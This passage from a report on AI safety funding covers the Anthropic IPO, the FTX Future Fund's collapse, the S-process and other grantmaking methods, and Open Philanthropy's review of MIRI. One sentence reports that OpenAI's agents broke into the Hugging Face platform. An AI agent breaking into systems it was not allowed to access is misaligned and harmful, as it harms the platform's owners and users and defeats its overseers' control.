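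Staff can sell earlier. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many. KSL adds that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

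Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* quotes a warning in the prospectus that share sales after the lock-up ends, or even the expectation of them, could lower the share price. Donors who all wait for the same date may therefore end up selling for less.

Some gifts will go first to a donor-advised fund. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy. An employee who moves shares into one cannot take them back, but charities receive nothing until the employee recommends a grant.

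### How much will go to AI safety?

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the staff money will go to organisations connected with effective altruism and AI safety research. Charities for global health, cash transfers and animal welfare are also preparing for donations. At least one founder plans to give to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children, the US Treasury secretary said in comments reported by KSL. The Public Benefit Fund's stated interests so far are large gifts to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and the effects of AI on work. None of these is AI safety in the sense used here, though a nonprofit that received a large gift might do safety research.

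Even a small share of the founders' giving would be a lot for a field this size. If they gave away their $112 billion evenly over 20 years, they would give $5.6 billion a year. One per cent of that would add $56 million a year to AI safety, about what SFF moves now. Thirty per cent would add $1.7 billion, nearly as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. The range is so wide that the $112 billion figure is almost useless for forecasting the field's income.

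Forecasts of philanthropic giving to all causes have the same limitation. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Coefficient's Alexander Berger has spoken of about $40 billion. Stan stresses that Berger's figure is a projection, not a commitment, and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

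### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already made plans that relied on one new fortune, which then vanished. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. At launch, the fund promised at least $100 million in its first year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, for AI safety, biosecurity and other work on the long-term future. By September the total was above $160 million. More than 100 regrantors distributed part of this money, so some recipients had barely dealt with the fund itself.

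In early November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees who had hired people because they were promised funding had to find another funder or let those people go. Open Philanthropy invited some grantees to apply for emergency support.

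Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's managers try to recover certain payments from the two years before the filing, a period that covered all of the Future Fund's grants because the fund was less than nine months old. In December 2022 FTX's new management asked recipients of its donations to return them voluntarily and reserved the right to sue. The Alignment Research Center, a technical research group, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX later went to court for information about $6.5 million it had given to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, made the largest known settlement in the field. It paid back about $26.8 million,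 equal to everything its British and American entities had received from FTX in 2022.

FTX was also linked to AI safety through its investment of about $500 million in Anthropic. Its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. Omidyar Network bought just under 50,000 of the shares together with the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, adding to the philanthropic money already in the company.

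Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud, and the fraud makes this case a poor guide to an ordinary crash. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, donors would have less to give and could easily leave commitments unpaid, as happened here, but no court would order a grantee to return an old grant as long as the donor stayed solvent.

### Donors who left with money in the bank

Grantees can also lose funding when their funder is as rich as ever. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop supporting several areas of its work, including wild animal welfare and the possible moral status of digital minds. Meta's shares were then well above their 2021 peak, so the couple was not short of money. Moskovitz's public comments at the time were mainly about limited attention and the controversy that some grants attracted. A grantee in one of these areas could have lost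 its main source of income even if it had met every target.

Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research in one of the areas that Good Ventures left. He told KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to matter more.

Some promised money never appears in later records of grants. In late 2023 the Navigation Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, advertised for someone to lead the distribution of $20 million a year for AI safety. Giving that much would have made it the fifth-largest funder in the 2025 column of Manifund's table. The fund isn't listed there, although the table includes funders that gave little more than $1 million. Manifund may have missed some of its grants, but AI safety organizations that had budgeted for $20 million a year from the fund would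 have been badly wrong.

These cases show a risk that would remain even if every donor held only government bonds. If Coefficient had given a third less in 2025, the field would have lost about $136 million, and the other funders in Manifund's table would together have had to give 87% more to replace it.

### Does the funding follow AI share prices?

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Coefficient, which funds Redwood, expects AI companies' stock market listings to increase philanthropic giving.

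This overstates the situation in 2026. Redwood's money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune that existed long before the AI boom. Meta now spends heavily on AI, but most of its income comes from advertising. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a funder that depends on an AI developer's shares, and it accounts for under 14% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for the year.

The evidence since 2022 is mixed on whether funding follows asset prices. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Open Philanthropy then paused most new grants aimed at the long-term future, including AI safety, and set a higher bar when it resumed in January 2023. That fits Stan's claim, but FTX had also collapsed in November 2022, so the share price was only one of the reasons. In 2024 Good Ventures left several areas even though Meta's shares had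 recovered. Even Tallinn, who had formally tied his giving to a price, did not follow it closely, and gave almost twice his minimum in 2023.

AI company valuations and AI safety grants have risen steeply since 2024. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, and Coefficient's annual AI safety commitments are on course to grow sixfold in two years. One increase could have caused the other, but more capable AI systems would also raise both, because investors pay more for companies whose products work and donors who fear those products give more to make them safe. Three yearly totals from one funder are too little data to tell which explanation is right.

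For the years after 2027, Stan's claim is much stronger, because the new money would come directly from AI shares. Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $80 million is in AI shares. If those shares fall by 80% and nothing else changes, they are worth $16 million, and the fund has $36 million left. At $10 million a year, its grants would last 3.6 years instead of ten. If it had promised grantees $40 million over four years, it could not pay them in full. Falls of this size are rare, but Meta's shares had one in 2022, and the Nasdaq index lost 78% between 2000 and 2002.

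A temporary rise in Anthropic's share price would leave its Public Benefit Fund permanently larger, provided that the board added shares during the rise. If the price rose by 50% and the board added its 2%, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% of the company, and its value would multiply by 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1. Anthropic has described no rule for taking shares back when the price falls, so if the price then returned to its starting level of $83, the fund would still be worth 40% more than at the start.

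The cause of a fall in AI shares matters as much as its size. If shares crashed because the technology had stalled, the field would have less money but perhaps also less to worry about. A crash caused by high borrowing costs or the recent turmoil at Nvidia, both of which KSL mentions, would cut funding without reducing the danger. The worst case is an AI accident that frightens investors, because donors would lose wealth just as demand for safety work jumped.

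### Selling, diversifying and committing in advance

Donors can reduce this risk by selling some of their AI shares and spreading the proceeds over other investments, or by giving money away before a crash. In the worked example, a fund that had cut its AI holding from 80% to 40% would have 0.2 × $40 million + $60 million = $68 million left after the same fall, almost twice what it would have had at 80%.

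Until recently, Anthropic's staff had little opportunity to sell their shares. In its 2025 buyback, employees with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The listing changes that in stages. The fixed trading plans make it hard to sell quickly on bad news, but an employee can use one to sell a set number of shares on a regular schedule, which is a sensible way to diversify. The founders don't need to keep their ordinary shares to retain voting control, because their single share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many ordinary shares they give away.

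Selling early, however, can mean missing large gains. The 2025 buyback valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and the listing valued it at about 24 times as much. The gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares in between, but an employee who sold in 2025 in order to give safely ended up with far less to give. Donors also have a principled reason to keep their shares, sometimes called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, safety work becomes more urgent and AI shares rise, so a donor who holds them is richest when money is most needed. This argument holds if progress is fast and profitable but fails if an accident frightens investors. A donor who worries about both possibilities has reason to hold some AI shares and sell the rest.

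A three-year grant protects the grantee from a market crash only if the funder pays it all at the start. If the funder pays in yearly instalments, the last one depends on how much money it still has in the third year. Donating shares to a donor-advised fund or foundation protects the money from the donor changing their mind, but its value still depends on the market until someone sells the shares. Grantees can keep a year's costs in reserve, but the reserve has to come out of a grant, so a funder has to agree to give an extra year's money for no extra work.

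## How do funders decide what to support?

A handful of people usually decide whether a group gets funding for one year, three years or not at all. At Coefficient, salaried staff investigate one project at a time. SFF recruits outside evaluators for each round and uses software to combine their opinions. Several newer programmes let one person approve a small grant within days.

### From an idea to a renewal at Coefficient

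Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, and sometimes its staff also come up with the project. While Julian Hazell worked there, he noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, should run one that taught practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and according to 80,000 Hours, it went ahead because of Hazell's advice and a grant from Coefficient. Grantmakers also look for people at conferences, and they read new research and ask the researchers what they would do with a million dollars. They sometimes publish a request for proposals, which can bring in 500 projects at once. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start AI safety organisations, with a list of initiatives it wants to fund. According to Manifund, it offers $200,000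 to $2 million for the earliest stage and from $20 million to more than $200 million for groups ready to expand.

An investigator who has spent months persuading someone to found an organisation is badly placed to conclude that it should not exist. Review by colleagues therefore matters more for grants to projects that the funder helped create than for ordinary applications.

During the investigation, the grantmaker asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes, to learn what extra money would buy. Grantmakers estimate some numbers, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress, but they rarely calculate the value of a whole AI safety grant.

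Grantmakers also check references, because applicants have reason to flatter themselves. They talk to former colleagues and to neutral experts who can judge the work. 80,000 Hours gives an example that blends several real cases. An applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get along with their current team. The grantmaker has to judge whether to mark the proposal down anyway and, if not, how to monitor the situation. Grantmakers also often say that somebody would not "come across well on Capitol Hill". That may be a correct prediction about Congress, but grantmakers can easily mistake personal taste for evidence when they make such judgements.

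The investigator then writes the case for colleagues who usually know the subject less well. A good write-up says which points the decision depends on and how strong the evidence is for each, so that the approvers can focus their objections on those points. Coefficient Giving's policy also requires the investigator to tell them about any conflict of interest at the start. Approvers sometimes ask for a narrower project or add money for another hire, and the investigator takes the new version back to the applicant. A few senior staff can skip most of these steps when they make "discretionary" grants from a small pool of money outside the standard approval process.

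When Coefficient Giving approves a grant, it may fund all of a group's work or only part of it, promise more money if the group reaches certain milestones, or fund the same team to do something else. Coefficient reports that in 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad. A typical American nonprofit can therefore expect the money roughly two to four months after an investigation starts.

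The most detailed public rules on grant renewal come from Coefficient Giving's animal welfare team, and its AI teams may work differently. *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* asks groups for a new budget, a list of their main accomplishments with evidence of progress towards their earlier goals, and goals for the next two years. If the team decides not to renew, it often pays for one more year at the same rate, which gives the group's staff time to find other money or other jobs. Some AI safety grantees have had much less warning. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantmakers who tried to tell a grantee that it was doing badly, but the grantee was still shocked when the funding ended. When check-ins are phone calls and nobody has to write a report, there may be no written record of a warning.

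### Hits-based giving

Coefficient practises hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. The favourite historical example is Katharine McCormick, who paid for the research that led to the birth control pill. In AI safety, Coefficient's Alexander Berger points to MATS, a training programme for researchers. It was a students' side project when Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 people at a time.

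Anyone can find examples like these by looking back for successes, so they don't show that a funder chooses grants well. The harder problem is that funders can seemingly use the theory to excuse any failure. If a grant achieves nothing, the funder can say that most grants were expected to achieve nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how far this objection goes. A funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, each with a 5% chance of producing something worth $40 million. The expected return is 20 × 0.05 × $40 million = $40 million, twice the cost, yet the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A worse funder, whose grants each have only a 1% chance of success, has an expected return of $8 million and about an 82% chance that all 20 fail. After 20 failures, an observer should think somewhat worse of the funder but could not confidently tell which kind it was.

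After 100 failures, bad luck is a much less plausible excuse. The good funder would fail that many times in a row only 0.6% of the time, compared with 37% for the bad one. Coefficient makes enough grants for this test, since the two funds that Manifund counts towards Coefficient's AI safety giving list 232 grants for 2025 alone. If a large funder is wrong, its record can therefore reveal it, provided that people can recognise a hit.

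Success is harder to judge in AI safety than in contraceptive research. A pill either prevents pregnancy or doesn't, but a research group can look successful merely because its funder has paid for it to grow. A funder can make failed grants harder to excuse by writing down beforehand how likely it thinks success is and what success would look like. The investigator's write-up is the natural place to do this, but outsiders can't check it unless the funder publishes it. Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant years ago and now gives only basic information for most.

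### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF's method, the S-process (for "simulation process"), also starts from what a group would do with more money. Each evaluator draws a curve, called a marginal value function, for each applicant, showing how much the next dollar is worth given what the applicant has already received. The curve normally slopes down because the first dollars might pay for a director and the last ones for a nicer office. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, software lets the evaluators take turns distributing money, and each evaluator's money goes where that evaluator's curve is highest. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their curves until the last meeting. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much it values letting each of them direct more money.

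Suppose that one evaluator, Ann, has $3 million to divide between organisations A and B. She values the next dollar to A at 10 − 5a, where a is what A has received so far in millions of dollars, and the next dollar to B at 6 − 2b. A's first dollar is worth 10 and B's only 6, so A gets everything until its value has dropped to 6, which happens at $0.8 million. After that, the software splits the money so that the two values stay equal. If they were unequal at the end, moving a dollar from the lower to the higher would do more good. So the result must satisfy

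10 − 5a = 6 − 2b, with a + b = 3.

Substituting 3 − a for b gives 10 − 5a = 2a, so a = 10/7. A gets about $1.43 million and B about $1.57 million. B gets more because A runs out of good uses for money sooner, even though A's first dollar was worth far more.

The precision is a little misleading. By Ann's own curves, giving each organisation $1.5 million would create only about 0.1% less value. Her guesses matter much more than the algebra. If she had valued A's first dollar at 6 instead of 10, A would have received $0.86 million, $570,000 less.

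A second evaluator, Ben, now joins Ann, and each directs half the money. Ben sees no value in A or B but is excited about organisation C, which Ann thinks is worthless. Ben gives his $1.5 million to C. Ann gives $1 million to A and $0.5 million to B, at which point both are worth 5 to her. C gets half the money even though Ann would have given it nothing, whereas a committee that required agreement would not have funded any of the three.

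When evaluators like the same organisations, one who expects a colleague to fund something has a reason to understate its value. Suppose Ann and Ben each take account of what the other has already given. If Ben cared only about B, he would give it $1.5 million, and Ann would give $1.43 million to A and her last $70,000 to B. The totals would be exactly what Ann would have chosen alone. If Ben cared only about A, both would start by funding A, and Ann would switch to B once A had $0.8 million. A would end with $1.9 million and B with $1.1 million, but Ann would have preferred to give nothing to A and leave it to Ben. Discussions between evaluators may expose this kind of understatement, or may help evaluators do it.

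The effect shown by organisation C is deliberate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025, twelve evaluators worked in a Main Track and two smaller tracks for projects on freedom and fairness. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the six Main Track evaluators recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the three on the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000, or 97% of its total. The announcement also lists a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, with two asterisks beside its name, which SFF uses to mark grants that evaluators publicly disagree with.

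FAR.AI, by contrast, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from a simulated evaluator that SFF added to the process, whose curves are an average of the other evaluators' curves. The simulated evaluator helps groups that many evaluators like moderately, which the rest of the process tends to neglect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from it.

Funding projects that even one evaluator is enthusiastic about suits hits-based giving, since an unusual idea rarely persuades a whole committee. It is riskier when a project could do harm. With enough evaluators, someone will be too optimistic about almost any project, and this process lets that person fund it. The others can discuss the project and distance themselves from it, but their objections don't cancel the grant.

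SFF's funders make final adjustments to the amounts and can also give money that the process did not recommend. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Jaan Tallinn had already decided to give it $1 million. The funders' curves can also change the results a great deal. In 2026 SFF planned to give $2–4 million through its Freedom Track but recommended $31.22 million, about half of the round, most likely because Tallinn and Moskovitz chose to defer heavily to the three people on that track. A recommendation also doesn't guarantee a grant. In 2026 the company that administers the process did not arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended.

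The method is only as good as the curves, which evaluators draw in a hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, was one of the three people on the 2025 Freedom Track, which recommended $13.99 million. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications. "Substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable," he says. One of his rules was to give low priority to all training programmes and other work that supports the field indirectly, because he expected other evaluators to favour it. This is sensible if he guessed right, but if several evaluators make the same guess about each other, a good training programme can go unfunded without anyone deciding that it should.

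### Faster routes

An SFF round takes six to eight months, too long for someone choosing between a project and a job offer. Several programmes scrutinise applications less so they can decide sooner. Most of the timings below are the funders' own, and many come from Manifund's bulletin, as of 1 November 2026.

| Route | Speed | Size of grants | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | Six to eight months | About $549,000 on average in 2026 | Twelve part-time evaluators, then the funders |
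| Lightcone Commons | About two months planned for the first round | One known grant of $275,000 | Fifteen part-time evaluators, then the funders |
| SFF Speculation Grants | Most paid within a month of approval | $10,000 to $520,000 for groups listed in 2025 | "Speculators" with budgets of their own |
| Manifund | Days, at its quickest | Up to $500,000; about $42,000 per project in 2026 | Individual donors and regrantors |
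| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Five days on average | Up to $20,000 | BlueDot |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has about 40 Speculators, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next round of SFF's slower process, and SFF says more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. One Speculator's quick decision therefore largely determines whether twelve evaluators will consider an application carefully.

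SFF's figures allow a rough comparison of its quick and slow funding decisions. In the 2025 round, Speculators had already paid out about $6.7 million to groups that the evaluators later recommended. About $590,000 of this, or 9%, exceeded what the evaluators thought those groups should get. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received $433,911, but the full round recommended only $289,000. The excess is fairly small given that the money went out months earlier. But the comparison covers only groups that the round recommended, so it leaves out the worst mistakes a Speculator could make. Speculators and evaluators may also share the same blind spots, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the grants were good.

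Manifund lets individuals whose judgement it trusts, called regrantors, make their own grant decisions, and both the proposals and the grants are public. The argument for this approach is that regrantors have local knowledge. When a project reaches a large funder after others have passed on it, the others may have known something bad about it. Mowshowitz advises donors to look instead for good people whom they know personally and other funders have not heard of, since a project that lacks funding for that reason is a real opportunity. A regrantor who funds acquaintances is following this advice, but a biased regrantor would also fund acquaintances. Strangers can object to a published proposal, although nobody has the job of reading it.

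Applying for one of BlueDot's Rapid Grants takes about 15 minutes. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each, excluding the newer Seed Grants. It spends longer on larger sums, with an average of 12 days for career grants and about four weeks for Seed Grants, both of which can reach $200,000.

Lightcone Commons tries to make the S-process itself faster. It aims to hold a round every month, and Oliver Habryka, who announced it, hopes to reach decisions in two to three weeks by early 2027. It hasn't reached that pace yet. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and by 1 November it had published no results, though at least one grantee had announced its grant. For urgent cases, it also lets invited "direct grantors" give money immediately, and the next round refunds them from whatever it allocates to the same project. A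 direct grantor who backs projects that the evaluators later reject presumably gets nothing back, so this route, unlike most quick grantmaking, automatically penalizes bad choices.

### Too few grantmakers

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused teams alone, so the true number may be near or above the top of his range, depending on how many of them investigate grants. On Hazell's estimate, the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 comes to about $31–62 million per full-time position, although part-time evaluators at SFF and Lightcone Commons direct some of that money.

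Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, gave a similar figure. He told potential recruits that a new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When Coefficient hired one fewer person, he said, the money usually sat in an account for another year. He was trying to attract applicants, so he had reason to make the job sound important. But Favaloro, who made technical grants when Coefficient was still Open Philanthropy, also said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving.

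Funders can give away $30 million with less work if they make larger grants. One grant like FAR.AI's $28.7 million would nearly be enough, whereas it would take about 4,200 grants of BlueDot's average size. A shortage of staff therefore pushes funders towards large grants to groups they already know, and a small, unfamiliar group may go unfunded even when its idea is better. Passing small grants to intermediaries is a sensible response, as Coefficient did in September 2026 when it handed its career grants to BlueDot.

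SFF, however, recommended over $63 million in its 2026 main round using twelve part-time evaluators. It is hard to see why Coefficient needs so many scarce specialists unless those evaluators chose badly, which would be a problem for SFF.

The two organisations do partly different jobs. SFF mostly picks from applications, many of them from established groups, whereas Coefficient increasingly works out what is missing and recruits someone to build it, which takes far more time per dollar. When Favaloro's team at Coefficient looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready to fund. More people reading applications would not have helped much with that. But this does not explain why known groups should have to wait. Coefficient's careers page also listed no open roles by mid-October 2026, perhaps because it had just filled them or lacked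 managers for more staff. Either way, a lack of willing candidates does not explain all of the staff shortage.

### Should they work more like ordinary foundations?

Many conventional foundations and public grant programmes use written scoring rules. They publish their goals, budget and timetable, along with the number of points an application can earn on each criterion. Reviewers apply the same scale to everyone, and applicants learn their scores. A housing programme, for example, might give a charity up to eight points for providing as many flats as it promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. A reviewer who favoured one charity would have to misstate a fact to raise its rank.

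AI safety arguably needs such rules more than housing does, because a housing funder that chooses badly will see empty flats, while an AI safety funder may never find out. Its way of choosing can go uncorrected for years, and if it isn't written down, nobody outside can point out the mistake. Written criteria also help applicants. A campaign group that knew how many meetings with legislators its funder expected for $2 million could turn the money down or change its plans before hiring anyone.

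Deciding what should earn points is difficult. Citations and meetings with legislators are easy to count, but a group can collect plenty of both without making anyone safer. Awarding points for them would encourage applicants to pursue whatever can be counted. Mowshowitz thinks even the ordinary application process distorts people's work, because those who must keep justifying themselves avoid ambitious projects that are hard to explain. He would rather funders gave unconditional grants to individuals who have already done well. He lives on such a grant himself, from anonymous benefactors, so he knows the benefits first-hand but is not neutral.

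Funders can also lose opportunities by deciding slowly. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other offers. Coefficient gave them money to start an organisation, and she thinks a slower process would probably have lost them.

Both arguments depend on the size of the grant. Coefficient's usual investigation takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. At $100 an hour, that is $2,000, which is more than a quarter of an average BlueDot grant but less than 0.01% of FAR.AI's. A sensible person's quick guess is good enough for a $7,000 grant, and a scoring panel would be a waste. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, and a few extra weeks for independent reviewers would be a small burden by comparison, unless the founders were about to walk away.

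Coefficient uses some conventional methods outside AI safety. Its animal welfare team asks for goals and measurable results two years ahead, and often provides an extra year of funding to ease the end of a grant. Animal charities can measure more of what they achieve, but an AI safety group can still set goals for hiring, training and workshops, as FAR.AI did.

Publishing criteria and reasons need not slow a decision. A funder writes its criteria once, and at Coefficient the reasons for most grants are already in the investigator's write-up. But publication can make people less candid. A former colleague may speak freely about an applicant's temper only if the applicant will never read it, and an investigator who expects publication may leave out the doubts that the approvers most need to see. A funder could publish its reasons without the references, but grantmakers in this field rely largely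 on their judgement of people, so that would sometimes mean leaving out the main reason for the grant.

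## How can a funder judge work that is not public?

A funder deciding whether to renew a grant can usually read some of the group's work, such as its papers. But some groups withhold research, evaluations or advice from the public, by choice or because a contract or the law requires it. These groups have little to show when they ask the funder to keep paying for work that almost nobody outside the group has seen.

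### Why groups keep work private

A group may fear that publishing a result would help someone build dangerous AI sooner. An outsider can't check whether that fear is justified without seeing the result. A trusted expert who sees it can form a view, although experts often disagree about what an idea will lead to.

A confidentiality agreement is the easiest reason for not publishing to verify. An AI company may require one before it lets an outside group test an unreleased model. The funder can ask to read the agreement, or ask the company to confirm that it exists. The agreement would explain why the group hasn't published its work, but the group's tests could still be poor.

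Policy advice often stays private because officials who ask for help with a bill may not want their opponents to know. A funder can ask the officials whether the advice was useful, though they have little reason to criticize free help. It is harder to determine how much credit a group deserves for an outcome. 80,000 Hours counts the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws among the influential work that relied on philanthropy. The moratorium's failure is public, but if a group claims to have supplied the winning argument in private, only a few people can confirm it.

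Groups also hold back work that is unfinished or has failed. A funder can check many claims that work is unfinished by waiting to see whether the paper appears when promised. Failure is harder to detect, because a group with nothing to publish looks the same from outside as a group whose results are too dangerous to publish.

### What the funder cannot see

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal (here the funder) pays an agent (the grantee) who knows more about the work. The funder can't directly observe how hard the grantee is trying or how good the work is. A shop owner who can't watch a salesman can at least count his sales. A funder of secret research lacks even the crude counts, such as papers and citations, that funders of public research fall back on.

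A single failure is weak evidence about a grantee's effort, just as it is about a hits-based funder's judgement. Paying only for breakthroughs would not solve this, because if a diligent team has a 10% chance of one, nine in ten diligent teams would go unpaid.

Even honest researchers can overrate their findings after working for years without outside criticism, and their opinion can then mislead a funder who relies on it.

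### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The best-documented case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field. It turned to technical research in 2013 and worked on questions in mathematics and logic that fell between academic subfields, so few people were clearly qualified to judge the results.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous 18 months. It wanted a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to learn what an extra hire might produce. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about computer systems that reason about computations like their own.

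Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), and two of them read each of the four papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

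MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on "logical induction", and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review, but no outside reviewer saw it. Because of the confidentiality, Open Philanthropy had to judge the result without most of its reviewers. It also relied a good deal on Christiano, who tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI and may have collaborated with MIRI on earlier work.

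The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was one paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

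MIRI had predicted that, without much more time for discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Afterwards MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and said they mostly matched its low-confidence predictions. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, described the reviews as a "very valuable record" of how experts had responded.

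If MIRI's prediction was right, the bad reviews were almost no evidence that the work was weak, because good work would have received them too. But any group with weak work could make the same prediction. Writing it down beforehand does make it more credible than an excuse invented afterwards.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It doubted its own verdict on MIRI's research, credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values long before most people took an interest, and wanted the field to include some researchers who thought differently from the rest. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case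 that the research was valuable.

### One enthusiastic reader

Within about a year, Open Philanthropy had a stronger case for funding MIRI. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's logical induction work very positively. The reviewer had an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, since it had by then made several others in AI safety.

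Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still pointed the other way, and Open Philanthropy said it remained sceptical. But the review changed Open Philanthropy's estimate of the chance that MIRI's research would be extremely valuable, which matters more than the average opinion in hits-based giving.

The review concerned a result that MIRI had wanted to keep confidential in 2016, when only two advisers could assess it. By the time of the new grant, MIRI was discussing the result openly, so anyone who understood the mathematics could assess it.

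### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

In 2017, MIRI began a new line of research into AI systems designed from the start so that people could understand and direct them, as an alternative to the way engineers train current systems. In November 2018, it announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

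In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gave five reasons for keeping MIRI's research private. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk. Its half-formed ideas would not be much use to others, just as Michael Faraday's lab notes were less useful than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later made of them. Researchers would move faster if they didn't have to explain and justify themselves to a wide audience. Some insights might help people build more powerful AI, and MIRI's staff thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about that. A private period also let them share an idea with colleagues at once and consider its dangers later, before releasing it more widely.

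Soares illustrated the danger with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by calculating a lower and an upper bound for each result. It makes calculations more reliable but doesn't speed up ordinary ones, so discoveries of that sort are safe to publish. Probability theory is a more worrying example because it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, which its inventors could not have foreseen. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own ideas would resemble.

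He also expected substantial drawbacks from keeping results private. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, receive less outside criticism, and do less to help other researchers. Donors would find it harder to know whether its work was worth supporting. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It seemed workable in 2018 partly because earlier donations had made money less scarce.

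### How donors responded

MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser four days after the announcement (MIRI, 2018). It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above the first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million. This is poor evidence about the policy, since donors could have had many other reasons to give less than MIRI hoped.

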